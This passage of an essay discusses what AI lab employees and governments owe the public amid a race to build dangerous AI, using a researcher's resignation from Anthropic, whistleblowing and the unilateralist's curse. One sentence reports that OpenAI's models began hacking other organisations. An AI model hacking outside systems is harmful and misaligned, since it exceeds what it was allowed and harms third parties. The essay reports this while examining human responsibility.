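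National laws would not remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the most optimistic government would still go first. If three governments each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a machine safe, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one went ahead. That is much lower than with ten companies, but still high for a mistake that would affect everyone. Governments also have interests of their own, as the doubts about the NSA's motives showed.

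Governments can't always keep secrets. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all had decided not to tell. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Their complaint was reasonable, but they could have campaigned for more public debate without explaining the mechanism. Readers in other countries who might use it also had no more right to decide than the four governments did.

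### What an employee owes

Most people who know how to build these machines are employees and can't decide alone what their company does. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slowdown. He had worked for three years on the initial training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", its internal chat system (quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*).

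An employee owes her employer the confidentiality she promised. When the method is dangerous, keeping it secret usually serves the public too, since publishing it would put more people at risk. A company can fairly ask her to protect its methods, but it has a much weaker claim to her silence about risks to everybody else. It is possible to disclose the risks without the method. The passages newspapers quoted from Coxon's posts, for example, contain warnings about the machines but no explanation of how to build them. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

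An employee's duty not to spread the method continues after she leaves. Even if she reveals no secrets, she takes her skills with her, so if she resigns in protest and joins a rival, she may speed up development of the machine she objects to. Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO on slowing* (2026).

She owes her colleagues a chance to hear her doubts and act with her, because a group that refuses together is much harder to replace than one person. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, signed the July petition partly to establish common knowledge, meaning that people know what the others think and know that the others know it too. An engineer who wrongly thinks she is alone in her doubts may never mention them. She also owes her colleagues some discretion about private conversations.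 Coxon came close to breaching that discretion when he wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press had expressed fear to him in private. He could reasonably answer that the public needed to know this.

The unilateralist's curse applies to warnings as well. If 1,000 employees know about a problem, the one who most overrates it may be the first to raise the alarm. But an employee needs less certainty to give a warning than to publish a method, because colleagues can correct a false alarm but can't recall a published method. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His agreement makes the warning more credible, though two people who worked at the same company might share the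 same mistakes.

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race. Anthropic could replace him, as the laboratory could have replaced George the chemist. He had more influence as a witness, but it is hard to say how much, because more than a thousand employees had already signed the petition and Altman said OpenAI had for weeks been discussing a slower pace.

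Earlier protests give little reason to expect quick results. In 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of racing recklessly and asked for better whistleblower protection. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of a team working on the risks of powerful AI, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." In September 2026, as Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. If the report is right, the 2024 protests had not made managers listen, and neither had employees who raised their concerns only inside the company.

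Resignations can make a company less careful. If 30 of 100 researchers would object to a dangerous training run and 20 of those 30 resign, only 10 of the remaining 80 would object. An employee who stays can refuse particular tasks and keep arguing, but she may get used to risks that would once have made her leave. She could take her concerns to outside evaluators, who don't report to her managers. That would help only if the company lets the evaluators see the evidence and publish what they find.
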